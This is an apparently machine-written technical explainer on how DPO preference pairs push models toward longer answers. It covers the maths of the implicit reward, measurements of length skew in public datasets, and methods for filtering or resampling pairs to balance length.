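# Length-balanced preference pairs and length-instruction training for direct preference optimization

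## How preference pairs teach a model to write longer answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Developers use DPO late in training, on a model that can already follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful or safer. A well-known side effect is that the model tends to write longer answers than before, often without a matching gain in quality, because the answer marked as better is often the longer one.

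Some researchers have responded by changing the training objective, and others by changing the data. The latter either balance the pairs so that the preferred answer is not systematically longer, or add prompts that state a length limit, so that length counts for or against an answer only as the prompt asks. How much changing the data can help depends on how the model learns to write longer answers.

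### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

A preference pair is a prompt *x* with a chosen answer *y_w* (the winner) and a rejected answer *y_l* (the loser). The older way to learn from such pairs is to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model earn high scores while keeping it close to the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the reward model is unnecessary.

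Their derivation starts from the older objective. For any reward *r*, the model that best trades high reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*)·exp(*r*/β). Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how much drift costs. Solving this for *r* gives β times the log of the trained model's probability over the reference model's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues then assume, with the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains only the two language models:

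$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\big]$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The model in training is π_θ, and the implicit reward is *r̂*.

In an invented example with β = 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability rises from −60 under the reference model to −55 under the trained model, while the rejected answer's falls from −40 to −43. The implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.3, so the gap is 0.8 and the loss is −log σ(0.8), about 0.37. Before training, both rewards were zero and the loss was 0.69. The chosen answer is still far less probable than the rejected one (−55 against −43), but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how the log-probabilities change relative to the reference model.

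The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes have the same weight, σ(*r̂*(*y_l*) − *r̂*(*y_w*)). That weight is 0.31 in the example and would be 0.69 if the gap had the opposite sign, so pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly affect the update more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

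### Length in the labels and length in the sum

The formula has no term for length, but length can enter through the labels. If raters pick the longer answer more often, length is one of the features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones, and training strengthens those features. This can happen even when raters are careful. Longer answers often contain more, as Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, so some of the preference for length is a preference for content. Length is also much easier for a model to learn than accuracy or good judgement.

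Length bias also comes from how the implicit reward is calculated, and would do so even if raters were indifferent to length. A language model writes in tokens (words or fragments of words), and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The implicit reward is therefore also a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer has more terms. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), Lu, Li and colleagues argue that this makes DPO overrate a chosen answer that is longer than its rival and underrate one that is shorter.

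In this example, two preference pairs have answers that are equally good token for token and differ only in length. In both pairs, training has raised the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 and of each rejected token by 0.02, and β is again 0.1.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | Gap | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long winner | 300 tokens | 100 tokens | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
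| Short winner | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.52 |

Under the implicit reward, the long winner wins easily and the short winner narrowly loses, though they differ only in length. Lu and colleagues then argue, less securely, that the overrated pairs contribute more to the gradient and so push the model towards verbosity. But the last column shows that the overrated pair gets less than half the weight of the underrated one, as Rafailov and colleagues designed. The long winner has an advantage because its gradient has more terms. It raises 300 chosen tokens at a weight of 0.21, which makes about 64 units of upward push, while the short winner raises 100 tokens at 0.52, which makes about 52. If β is doubled to 0.2, the order reverses, at roughly 21 against 55. At the start of training, when every gap is zero and every weight is one half, the long winner does have three times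 the upward push.

The sign of the per-token changes also matters. If training had lowered all the log-probabilities, by 0.02 per chosen token and 0.05 per rejected token, the two gaps in the table would swap and the short winner would be overrated instead. The loss allows this. Summing over tokens therefore ties the implicit reward to length, but experiments are needed to show whether it makes a model wordier.

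Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another argument. The probability of an answer is a product of numbers below one, so it shrinks quickly as the answer grows. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable answer, usually the longer one. They infer that when the chosen answer is longer, the loss mostly raises its probability. When the chosen answer is shorter, the loss mostly lowers the probability of the long rejected answer, which does not teach the model to write the short one. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and the imbalance cancels in the gradient with respect to those parameters, where Rafailov and colleagues show that both log-probabilities have equal weight. The argument is therefore weaker than it first appears, although lowering the probability of a long answer still does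 not by itself produce a short one.

Lu and colleagues drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of model-written answers scored by GPT-4. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on each set. The starting model averaged 49.7% over five accuracy benchmarks. Training on the long winners raised the average to 51.0%, while training on the short winners lowered it to 40.6%, with a drop from 37% to 6% on a test of instruction-following. The two sets differ in their labels as well as in their sums, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations. When the loss was changed to compare equal numbers of tokens from each answer, the same short-winner pairs gave 49.7%, so a good part of the damage came from the sum. These results show that DPO handles short winners badly,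 but they measure accuracy and not the length of the resulting answers.

### How much longer the answers become

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) conducted what was, as far as they knew, the first study of the length problem in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the Reddit TL;DR summaries. The chosen answers are only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, by about four tokens in the dialogues and under three in the summaries. They trained with three values of β and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. On average, these answers were about twice as long as either the chosen or the rejected answers in the training data. Smaller values of β, which let the model move further from the reference model, produced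 longer answers.

Most of the lengthening came early. In a run on the dialogue data, the answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate also peaked then, and with further training only the length of its answers and its distance from the reference model kept growing.

A win rate is the share of comparisons against a baseline answer that a judge, usually another language model, awards to the tested model. Such judges favor long answers, so the early peak may partly reflect this bias, as Park and colleagues suspect. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the bias can change a score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Prompting the baseline model to be as detailed as possible raised its win rate from 50%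 to 64.3%, while prompting it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and the difference in length between the two answers. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won had the answers been equally long. The same prompts moved the baseline model's win rate less on this measure, though it still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of human voters on the Chatbot Arena website, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can still have a good length-controlled win rate and write answers twice as long as its users want, because the correction changes only the score.

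Park and colleagues argue that a small preference for longer answers grows into a doubling of length because the model starts to write answers unlike any in the training data. They computed the implicit reward for the answers in the dataset and found little or no correlation with length. For answers that the trained model itself wrote, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the reward. In their account, the model learns a slight preference for length, and its answers then move outside the range that raters compared, where nothing in the data corrects that preference.

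The measurement fits that account, but it also fits another explanation. On average, each token a model samples is more probable under that model than under the reference model. The implicit reward adds up these small differences, so it grows with length even when the model has no particular preference for long answers. Some of the 30 to 46% may therefore be another effect of summing over tokens.

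DPO does not always double the length of a model's answers. When Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback, its average answer on a multi-turn test grew from 252 tokens to 276, or about 9%. Lu and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model went from 262 tokens to 372 on AlpacaEval prompts, while Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training, stayed at about 420. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports increases of 96 tokens for a half-billion-parameter model and 68 for an eight-billion-parameter one on MultiPref, a set of comparisons by human annotators. The increase depends a good deal on the starting model, and may be small if that model has already had preference training.

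### Does DPO follow the direction of a difference?

If the labels alone can drive the growth, a model trained on pairs that differ in one countable feature should move in the direction of the difference, perhaps well past the answers it has seen. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using the number of bold section headings as the feature. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with an exact number of bold sections, checked the counts with a program, and collected 16,384 training examples. Before this training, the model averaged 5.9 bold sections per answer on prompts that asked for some.

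They then ran DPO with three-section answers as chosen and two-section answers as rejected. The model usually wrote more sections than either. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-section answers alone lowered the section count to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1. In one printed example, the model had made nearly every word its own bold heading. When the labels were swapped, so that two-section answers were chosen and three-section answers rejected, the count fell to 1.1. When the chosen and rejected answers both had three sections, it ended at 6.1, almost where it began.

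This is good evidence about length, though only by analogy. The model moved in the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected answers, far beyond anything in the data, instead of stopping at the level of the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues normalised the loss for length in all their DPO runs, so the raw sum over tokens is an unlikely cause. They also picked the learning rate and β by results on a validation set, so 81.1 may be at the high end of what such pairs produce. The run with equal counts matters most for data repairs, because it suggests that a feature stays roughly where it was when the two answers do not differ on it.

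Preference pairs can also teach a model to write shorter answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes training on pairs whose chosen answers follow a short template and whose rejected answers are long free-form text. Before DPO, the model already skipped the reasoning that the prompt asked for, and its answers were 28 words long. Plain DPO shortened them to 15 words because the rejected answers gave correct reasons, so training against them also trained the model against giving reasons. A correction for length bias can therefore make a model too terse if it favors short answers too strongly.

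### Where each repair acts

Balancing the pairs so that chosen answers are longer about as often as they are shorter, and by similar amounts, stops the labels from favoring longer answers. The equal-count run of Geng and colleagues gives reason to expect that the model's typical answer length will then stay about the same. In that run, however, the two answers in each pair had equal length, whereas a balanced dataset can contain many pairs with large differences that cancel only on average. Each of those pairs still has an unequal number of terms in its two sums. Keeping only pairs of nearly equal length would address both the labels and the sums, but it would discard much of the data.

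Changes to the loss mainly address the sum of log-probabilities over an answer's tokens. They average over tokens, sample equal numbers of tokens from each answer, or discount the extra part of the longer answer. The penalty that Park and colleagues add to the loss also counteracts the labels' bias toward longer answers, because it gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter and less to pairs in which it is longer.

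Length-instruction training puts the wanted length into the prompt. A long answer loses if it breaks the stated limit but can win under a looser one, so the model has to learn that the right length depends on the request. For prompts that state no limit, the method changes neither the tilt toward long winners in the original pairs nor DPO's sum of token log-probabilities, and those pairs are still the model's only examples.

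## Measuring how much longer the chosen answers are

Length skew is the tendency of chosen answers in a preference dataset to be longer than rejected ones. A developer can measure it before training, using only the answers, their labels and a rule for counting length. It is harder to tell whether the skew is a mistake in the labels.

### The share of pairs in which the longer answer wins

The simplest statistic is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. It equals the accuracy of always guessing that the longer answer was chosen. When the share is above 50%, this guess beats chance, so a model can gain accuracy just by learning to favor length.

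*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), which introduced length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), reports length counts for 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written conversations. In each pair, the chosen answer is the one human annotators ranked highest, and the rejected answer is the one they ranked second. The chosen answer is longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and in the other 223 the two answers are within 10 words of each other. The chosen answer is therefore longer in 59.2% of all pairs, or 63.6% if near-ties are excluded. Either figure is fair, but a comparison between datasets needs to treat near-ties the same way in both.

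Other datasets have similar figures. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of always picking the longer answer on three datasets with very different kinds of label. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of pairs won by the longer answer in a test set from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The largest count comes from *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), which examines user votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The shorter answer won in 40.3% of those pairs. The total includes pairs of equal length, so the longer answer won in at most 59.7%.

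| Dataset | What decided the winner | Chosen answer longer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (question answering) | Human raters | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Anthropic dialogues, test set | Human raters | 58% | Zhao and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant, 3,200 pairs | Human rankings | 59.2% (63.6% without near-ties) | *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Upvotes | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
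| Arena, 155,577 pairs | Users' votes | at most 59.7% | Driss and colleagues |
| RLCD (dialogues) | The prompt behind each answer | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |

The skew looks larger when only clear differences count. For MultiPref, *BA-DPO* calls an answer long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. One answer is long in 58.7% of the judgments, and it wins 73% of those. The odds are 2.7 to 1, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are 0.99. Log-odds are zero at an even split and are on the same scale as reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model. The WebGPT log-odds are only 0.23, though part of the gap comes from the near-equal pairs that the WebGPT count includes.

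### The size of the differences

The share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer treats a difference of five words the same as one of five hundred, so it helps to look at the mean and median differences too. Suppose the chosen answer is longer by 12, 15, 20, 25 and 30 words in five pairs and shorter by 142 words in a sixth. The mean difference is −6.7 words, which suggests a slight skew towards short answers, but the median is +17.5 words and the chosen answer is longer in five of the six pairs.

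Published audits often report only mean lengths. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports means of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, a gap of under 2%. The medians are much lower, at 739 and 716, as they would be if a minority of answers were very long. In such data a few pairs can change the mean substantially, so a small gap between means is weak evidence of balance.

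A histogram of the length differences is more informative. In length-balanced data it is symmetric around zero, so the chosen answer is, for example, 20 words longer about as often as it is 20 words shorter. *VideoRewardBench* (2025), a test set of 1,563 pairs about videos, is nearly balanced. Its chosen answers average 102.9 words and its rejected answers 104.6, and the histogram is bell-shaped and centered on zero.

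That histogram shows each difference as a percentage of the chosen answer's length, which slightly distorts the comparison. If the rejected answer is twice as long, the difference is +100%, but if the chosen answer is twice as long, it is −50%. The logarithm of the length ratio has the same magnitude in both cases.

Plotting how often the longer answer wins at each length gap also helps. In MultiPref, the win rate barely changes with the gap. When *BA-DPO* requires a length ratio of at least 1.25, the longer answer wins about 71% of the time (log-odds 0.91), and at a ratio of 3 it wins about 74% of the time (log-odds 1.05). If the win rate rose steeply with the gap, the pairs with the largest gaps would account for most of the skew, which would call for a different correction.

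### Breaking the figures down

Length differences in opposite directions can cancel out across a dataset, so the same statistics should also be computed for each prompt type and source. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) found almost no length difference over its whole dataset, but a strong preference for longer answers in the subset of pairs representing AI professors' preferences.

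The length difference can also depend on the source of the answers. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) built pairs for two language models by the same method. The preferred answers were generally shorter than the rejected ones in the Phi-3 data and generally longer in the Llama3 data, so a single figure for the combined data would not have described either set.

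### Words, tokens and ties

Measuring length in words, tokens or characters can give different results. The implicit reward in DPO is a sum over tokens, so a developer who worries about that sum should count with the trained model's own tokenizer. Users think in words, and prompts that set a length limit usually do so in words. Answers with equal word counts can differ systematically in their number of tokens. *BA-DPO* added signatures to answers and found that, under the tokenizer of the Qwen models, first names common among white Americans took about one token each, while those common among Black Americans took about two. Word counts also depend on how words are defined. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses a standard splitting program and leaves out punctuation.

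A tie band, the range within which two answers count as equally long, excludes trivial differences from the statistics. The fixed band of 10 words suits answers of a few hundred words, but in RLCD, where the average answer has 45 tokens, it would count many real differences as ties. A band defined by a ratio adapts to the length of the answers, but it treats 10 words against 15 the same as 400 against 600. Without a band, nearly every pair has a longer answer (99.5% of pairs in MultiPref), so the share of pairs with a longer chosen answer mixes clear differences with accidental ones. It is safest to report this share under two or three bands, as *BA-DPO* does with its ratios.

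### Why a small skew can matter

Even if the longer answer wins only 56% of the time across a dataset, the pairs from which a model learns most easily may be much more skewed toward longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models over several passes through the data and recorded the model's confidence on each pair, meaning its score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one.

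The model's confidence in the chosen answer stayed near zero for most pairs, so it had learned little from them. When the pairs were grouped by this confidence, the accuracy of the "longer wins" rule rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The chosen answer was usually the longer one where the model was confidently right, and usually the shorter one where it was confidently wrong.

Length works the same way on every prompt, while quality takes many forms, so even a weak preference for length can dominate a stronger preference for quality. On WebGPT, the ordinary reward model reached 61.5% accuracy, not far above the 55.7% from always choosing the longer answer. When it scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. DPO fits its implicit reward to the same kind of pairs with the same kind of loss, so the same argument probably applies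 to it.

The skew also inflates the scores developers use to judge their models. Zhao and colleagues point out that always picking the longer answer would be right on the 58% of their test pairs where the chosen answer is longer. They therefore report accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen answer and pairs with a longer rejected one. A large gap between the two is a sign that the model relies on length.

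Park and colleagues found that training can then enlarge the skew, but the size of the skew in the labels does not by itself predict this growth. The MultiPref annotators favored answers with Markdown formatting about as strongly as long ones, at log-odds of 0.98, yet in *BA-DPO* ordinary DPO barely raised the share of formatted answers. Only 26.4% of the judgments compared a formatted answer with an unformatted one, which may be part of the reason. Length also enters DPO through the sum of log-probabilities over tokens, to which formatting adds only a few tokens.

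### Where the skew comes from

Part of the length gap comes from human raters, who chose the longer answer more often than not in every human-labelled dataset in the table. Their preference seems to depend partly on whether they read or hear the answer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 people rated answers as either text or audio. Longer answers got higher ratings in both forms, but the effect was stronger for text (a coefficient of 4.92, against 3.52 for audio). The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the difference is real, part of the preference comes from how a long text looks on the page or how easily a reader can skim it.

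Developers often have language models label the pairs because they cost much less than human raters, but these models can also favor longer answers. In an early test, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers from one small model, using 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts. They ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a draw if the verdict changed. GPT-4 preferred longer answers, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large.

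The longer answers might really have been better, so they compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in Anthropic's dialogues, using the human choices as the standard. GPT-4 usually agreed with the humans when they had chosen the longer answer, but it still tended to pick the longer answer when they had chosen the shorter one. The human raters also leaned towards longer answers, so GPT-4 added to an existing preference.

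GPT-4 is now an old judge, and studies from 2026 disagree about its successors:

- *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, although their bias towards an answer's position in the prompt had almost disappeared.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for each of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of test questions. It used a single rubric and one fixed way of measuring length differences, and it warns against generalizing the result.
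- In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones.

These tests measured different things, so a judge can pass one and fail another. Anyone who uses a model to label pairs should measure the length skew of that model's verdicts on the prompts being labeled.

Reward models can also supply the labels. *PIKA* (2025) used one to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and found the chosen answers 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The reward model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of the prompts, which *PIKA* interprets as a sign that length is not the dominant factor. That is reasonable, but the reward model still chose the longest answer about 1.5 times as often as the 20% expected by chance.

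Skew can arise even without a judge comparing the answers. RLCD, which has the largest share in the table, generates the preferred and rejected answers with different prompts, for example by adding an instruction to be unhelpful, and labels them according to the prompt. The unhelpful answers tend to be shorter. Skew can also arise when a strong model that writes long answers is compared with a weak one that writes short answers, because raters who judge only quality will still pick the longer answer most of the time. A developer can check for this by computing the skew only on pairs in which the same model wrote both answers.

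### When the longer answer deserves to win

The skew towards longer answers is not necessarily an error, since longer answers often contain more information. *Judging the Judges* includes pairs in which one answer is a truncated version of the other, so preferring the longer one is correct. All five judges did so, with accuracies between 88% and 100%.

It would be convenient if enough votes could separate the value of length from the raters' taste for it. *BA-DPO* proves that they can't. Its model of the votes adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. If δ is 1 for the markedly longer answer of a pair and 0 for the other, rater *k* prefers answer *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability

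$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

Here *r* is the true worth of an answer, θ*ₖ* is how much rater *k* overvalues length, and σ is the logistic function as before. If we add any constant *c* to *r* for every long answer and subtract *c* from every θ*ₖ*, the two changes cancel. Every probability stays the same, so the new values fit the votes exactly as well as the old ones.

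If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equally good answers 73% of the time, as in MultiPref, the log-odds of picking it are 0.99. The extra length could be worth 0.99 and the raters unbiased, or it could be worth nothing and the raters overvalue it by 0.99. It could also be worth 1.5 and the raters undervalue it by 0.51. More votes would make the 0.99 estimate more precise, but they would not help separate the value of length from the raters' bias.

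The votes determine how much more one rater values length than another, provided that a chain of shared comparisons connects them. If one rater's log-odds of choosing the longer answer on such pairs are 1.4 and another's are 0.6, the first values length 0.8 log-odds more than the second. These differences may help identify unusual raters, but the two raters could be right on average, or both could be wrong in the same direction.

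### Evidence from outside the votes

The votes alone cannot show how much of the 0.99 reflects the real value of length and how much reflects bias. The most direct way to separate the two would be to collect judgments from raters known to be unbiased. Their θ is zero by assumption, so their votes would measure the value of length, and subtracting that from 0.99 would give the other raters' bias. *BA-DPO* leaves this to future work, and it is not obvious how to verify that raters are unbiased without already knowing the right answer.

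Checkable tasks avoid that difficulty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school mathematics, where a solution can be correct at any length. It had a model pad correct solutions to an average of 477 words and tested whether differences in length could lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. Under its standard, scores may depend on length as long as length does not override correctness. *Judging the Judges* also uses padded answers, since filler adds nothing and a preference for it must be bias. Neither test covers the common case in which the extra words are partly useful.

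Where no answer key exists, experts can score answers against explicit criteria and compare the scores with the votes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for clinical questions. The winning answers were systematically longer, but more strongly preferred answers tended to score lower on the criteria most critical to safety. In that setting, much of the skew toward longer answers looks like error, at least for a developer whose main concern is safety.

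Another option is to vary length deliberately. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to compare legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. They also had lawyers judge pairs again after reversing which document was longer. By their own account, this does not separate length bias from quality. Rewriting a document to a new length usually changes its content as well.

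### What a 50:50 balance assumes

Plain DPO counts every vote as evidence of quality, which is equivalent to setting θ to zero for every rater. Balancing the pairs until the longer answer wins half the time treats the whole skew toward longer answers as bias. The votes give no reason to prefer either assumption.

Suppose careful, unbiased readers would pick the long answer in 60% of the MultiPref pairs with a clear difference, a log-odds of 0.41. Then 0.58 of the observed 0.99 is bias, and balancing the pairs 50:50 instead of 60:40 also removes the real preference of 0.41. If those readers would pick the long answer only 40% of the time, the right target is 40:60, and a 50:50 balance leaves a bias of 0.41 toward long answers. For some features a fair rate is easy to state. For example, a model that signs its answers with a made-up name should use men's and women's names equally often. *BA-DPO*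 notes that length has no such rate.

Even balance therefore works best as a default. If Geng and colleagues' equal-count run is a guide, it should keep the model's answers about as long as the reference model's. That is reasonable if the reference model's answers are about the right length, but much less so if earlier training had already made them too long.

The default can also do harm on prompts that call for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments with reward models, reports that length balancing lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favor the longer answer. One way to limit this harm is to choose the target separately for each prompt type and leave the skew alone where outside evidence suggests that longer answers are better.

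Some prompts have no single correct answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences, a few paragraphs or several pages could satisfy. The best length depends on who is asking and whether they are reading on a phone or a laptop, so a rater comparing two answers without that context cannot tell which length is better.

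## Filtering and resampling pairs to balance length

The simplest way to balance a preference dataset by length is to remove some of its pairs. This requires no new answers or labels, only the answer lengths already counted to measure the skew. The procedures differ in which pairs they remove and how much of the length difference they leave. The 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs are a convenient test case, with 1,894 long winners (pairs whose chosen answer is longer), 1,083 short winners and 223 near-ties.

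### Capping the length ratio

A developer can cap the length ratio, for example by keeping only pairs in which the longer answer has at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one. The cap mainly affects the sum of log-probabilities in DPO's implicit reward, because answers of similar length have similar numbers of terms. In the earlier example of answers that differ only in length, the reward gap was 1.3 when the chosen answer had 300 tokens and the rejected one had 100, and −0.1 with the lengths swapped. With lengths of 150 and 100 tokens, the two gaps are 0.55 and 0.20. With 110 and 100, they are 0.35 and 0.28, so the gap depends little on which answer is longer.

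A cap does much less to reduce how often the labels favor the longer answer. In MultiPref, the longer answer's win rate barely changes with the length gap, so removing the pairs with the largest ratios would leave the longer answer with almost as large a majority as before. A tight cap, just below a ratio of 1.5, would also remove more than half of the MultiPref judgments. It makes more sense to use a loose cap to trim a few extreme pairs before applying another procedure.

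### Equalizing the two directions

To balance the two groups, a developer removes random pairs from the larger one until both are the same size. In the OpenAssistant data, this removes 811 of the 1,894 long winners, which is 43% of the long winners and 25% of the whole dataset. The near-ties can stay because they barely affect the balance. If the longer answer wins a share *p* of the pairs and there are no ties, the procedure discards a share 2*p* − 1 of the pairs, which is 20% when *p* is 0.6 and 46% when *p* is 0.73.

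A developer who can't spare the pairs can repeat the smaller group instead. Each short winner would then appear 1.75 times on average, which gives the model more chances to memorize it. Or the developer can draw a new random subset of the long winners for each pass through the data, which would leave only about 8% of them unused after three passes.

Two groups with the same number of pairs can still have length differences of different sizes. The table below splits the two OpenAssistant groups by the size of the length difference. The totals are real, but the split into rows is invented.

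| Difference in words | Long winners | Short winners | Long winners left after equalizing totals | Long winners left after matching each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–50 | 560 | 420 | 320 | 420 |
| 51–100 | 480 | 300 | 275 | 300 |
| 101–200 | 520 | 250 | 297 | 250 |
| Over 200 | 334 | 113 | 191 | 113 |
| Total | 1,894 | 1,083 | 1,083 | 1,083 |

If the average length differences in the four rows are 30, 75, 150 and 300 words, and near-ties count as zero, the chosen answers are 39 words longer on average before any filtering. They are still 11 words longer after the developer equalizes the total numbers of long and short winners. This is because random removal cuts the long winners in every row by the same proportion, and their majority was largest in the rows with the largest differences. The last row still has 191 long winners and 113 short ones.

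This happens whenever the longer answer's win rate rises with the length gap. If the win rate is the same at every gap, equal counts are enough. The win rate in MultiPref is close to constant. If a developer equalized the counts among its pairs with a length ratio of at least 1.25, the longer answer would still win about 54% of the pairs with a ratio of at least 3.

### Matching the differences bin by bin

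Singhal and colleagues balance the size of the length differences as well as their direction. They sort the pairs into 10-token bins by length difference, then subsample the larger bin of each opposite pair until the two match. For example, they keep equal numbers of pairs in which the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer and 20 tokens shorter. The histogram of differences is then symmetric around zero.

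In the table, matching each row removes 811 pairs, as many as equalizing the totals. The two procedures remove the same number whenever the longer answer has the majority in every bin. Matching removes more if some bins lean the other way, which happens more often by chance when the bins are narrow. Narrow bins also hold few pairs at large differences. A bin for differences of 410 to 420 tokens might contain three pairs won by the longer answer and none won by the shorter, and matching would remove all three. Bins that widen as the difference grows, or bins on the logarithm of the length ratio, discard fewer pairs.

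How exact the match needs to be depends partly on β. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss, without assuming that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that a prompt's chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, and obtain

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

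Suppose answers of a certain length are 10% more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, but are otherwise no different from other answers. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the formula multiplies their probability by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, before rescaling. The effect should be smaller in practice, because training stops well short of the minimum and a neural network cannot fit each answer separately. Still, the exponent helps explain why a difference of a few tokens in the data can become a large one in the model's answers, and why even a small remaining imbalance is worth removing.

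The formula also shows that DPO can learn a length preference even when the length differences are symmetric. Suppose that for some type of prompt every chosen answer has about 200 words, while half the rejected answers have 100 and half have 300. The differences are +100 and −100 equally often, so their histogram is symmetric. But only the chosen answers have 200 words, so DPO would push the model towards that length. Raters may really prefer medium-length answers, in which case the push is desirable. To check for this pattern, a developer should plot the chosen and rejected lengths separately as well as their differences.

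### Moving only part of the way

Some of the raters' preference for longer answers may be deserved, so a developer may want to reduce the skew without removing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, give a rule for this. They compute the share *f*⁺ of pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one and the share *f*⁻ of the remaining pairs. They then replace *f*⁺ with

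$$\hat f^{+} = \frac{\exp(f^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(f^{+}/\tau)+\exp(f^{-}/\tau)}$$

and *f*⁻ with 1 − *f̂*⁺. The temperature τ controls how far the split moves. Only the difference between the shares matters, because the formula is equivalent to σ((*f*⁺ − *f*⁻)/τ).

Without the near-ties, long winners make up 0.636 of the OpenAssistant pairs and short winners 0.364. With τ = 1, the new share of long winners is σ(0.272), or 0.568, so the split goes from 64:36 to about 57:43. A developer who keeps every short winner reaches that split by dropping 472 long winners, whereas an even split would require dropping 811. With τ = 2 the split is 53:47, and it approaches 50:50 as τ grows.

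Low temperatures make the length imbalance worse. The OpenAssistant split stays at 64:36 at τ ≈ 0.49 and widens to 75:25 at τ = 0.25. For any mildly skewed dataset, the temperature that leaves the split unchanged is just below 0.5, so a developer should check the resulting split before sampling.

Zhang and colleagues train on only 30% of their pairs at this stage, so they can balance length with almost no further loss of data. In the OpenAssistant data, 30% of the 2,977 pairs without near-ties is 893. Under the rule, the sample needs 507 long winners and 386 short ones, and there are enough of both. The shares must apply to the size of the whole sample. Taking 0.3 × 0.568 of the long winners and 0.3 × 0.432 of the short winners would instead give a ratio of about 70:30.

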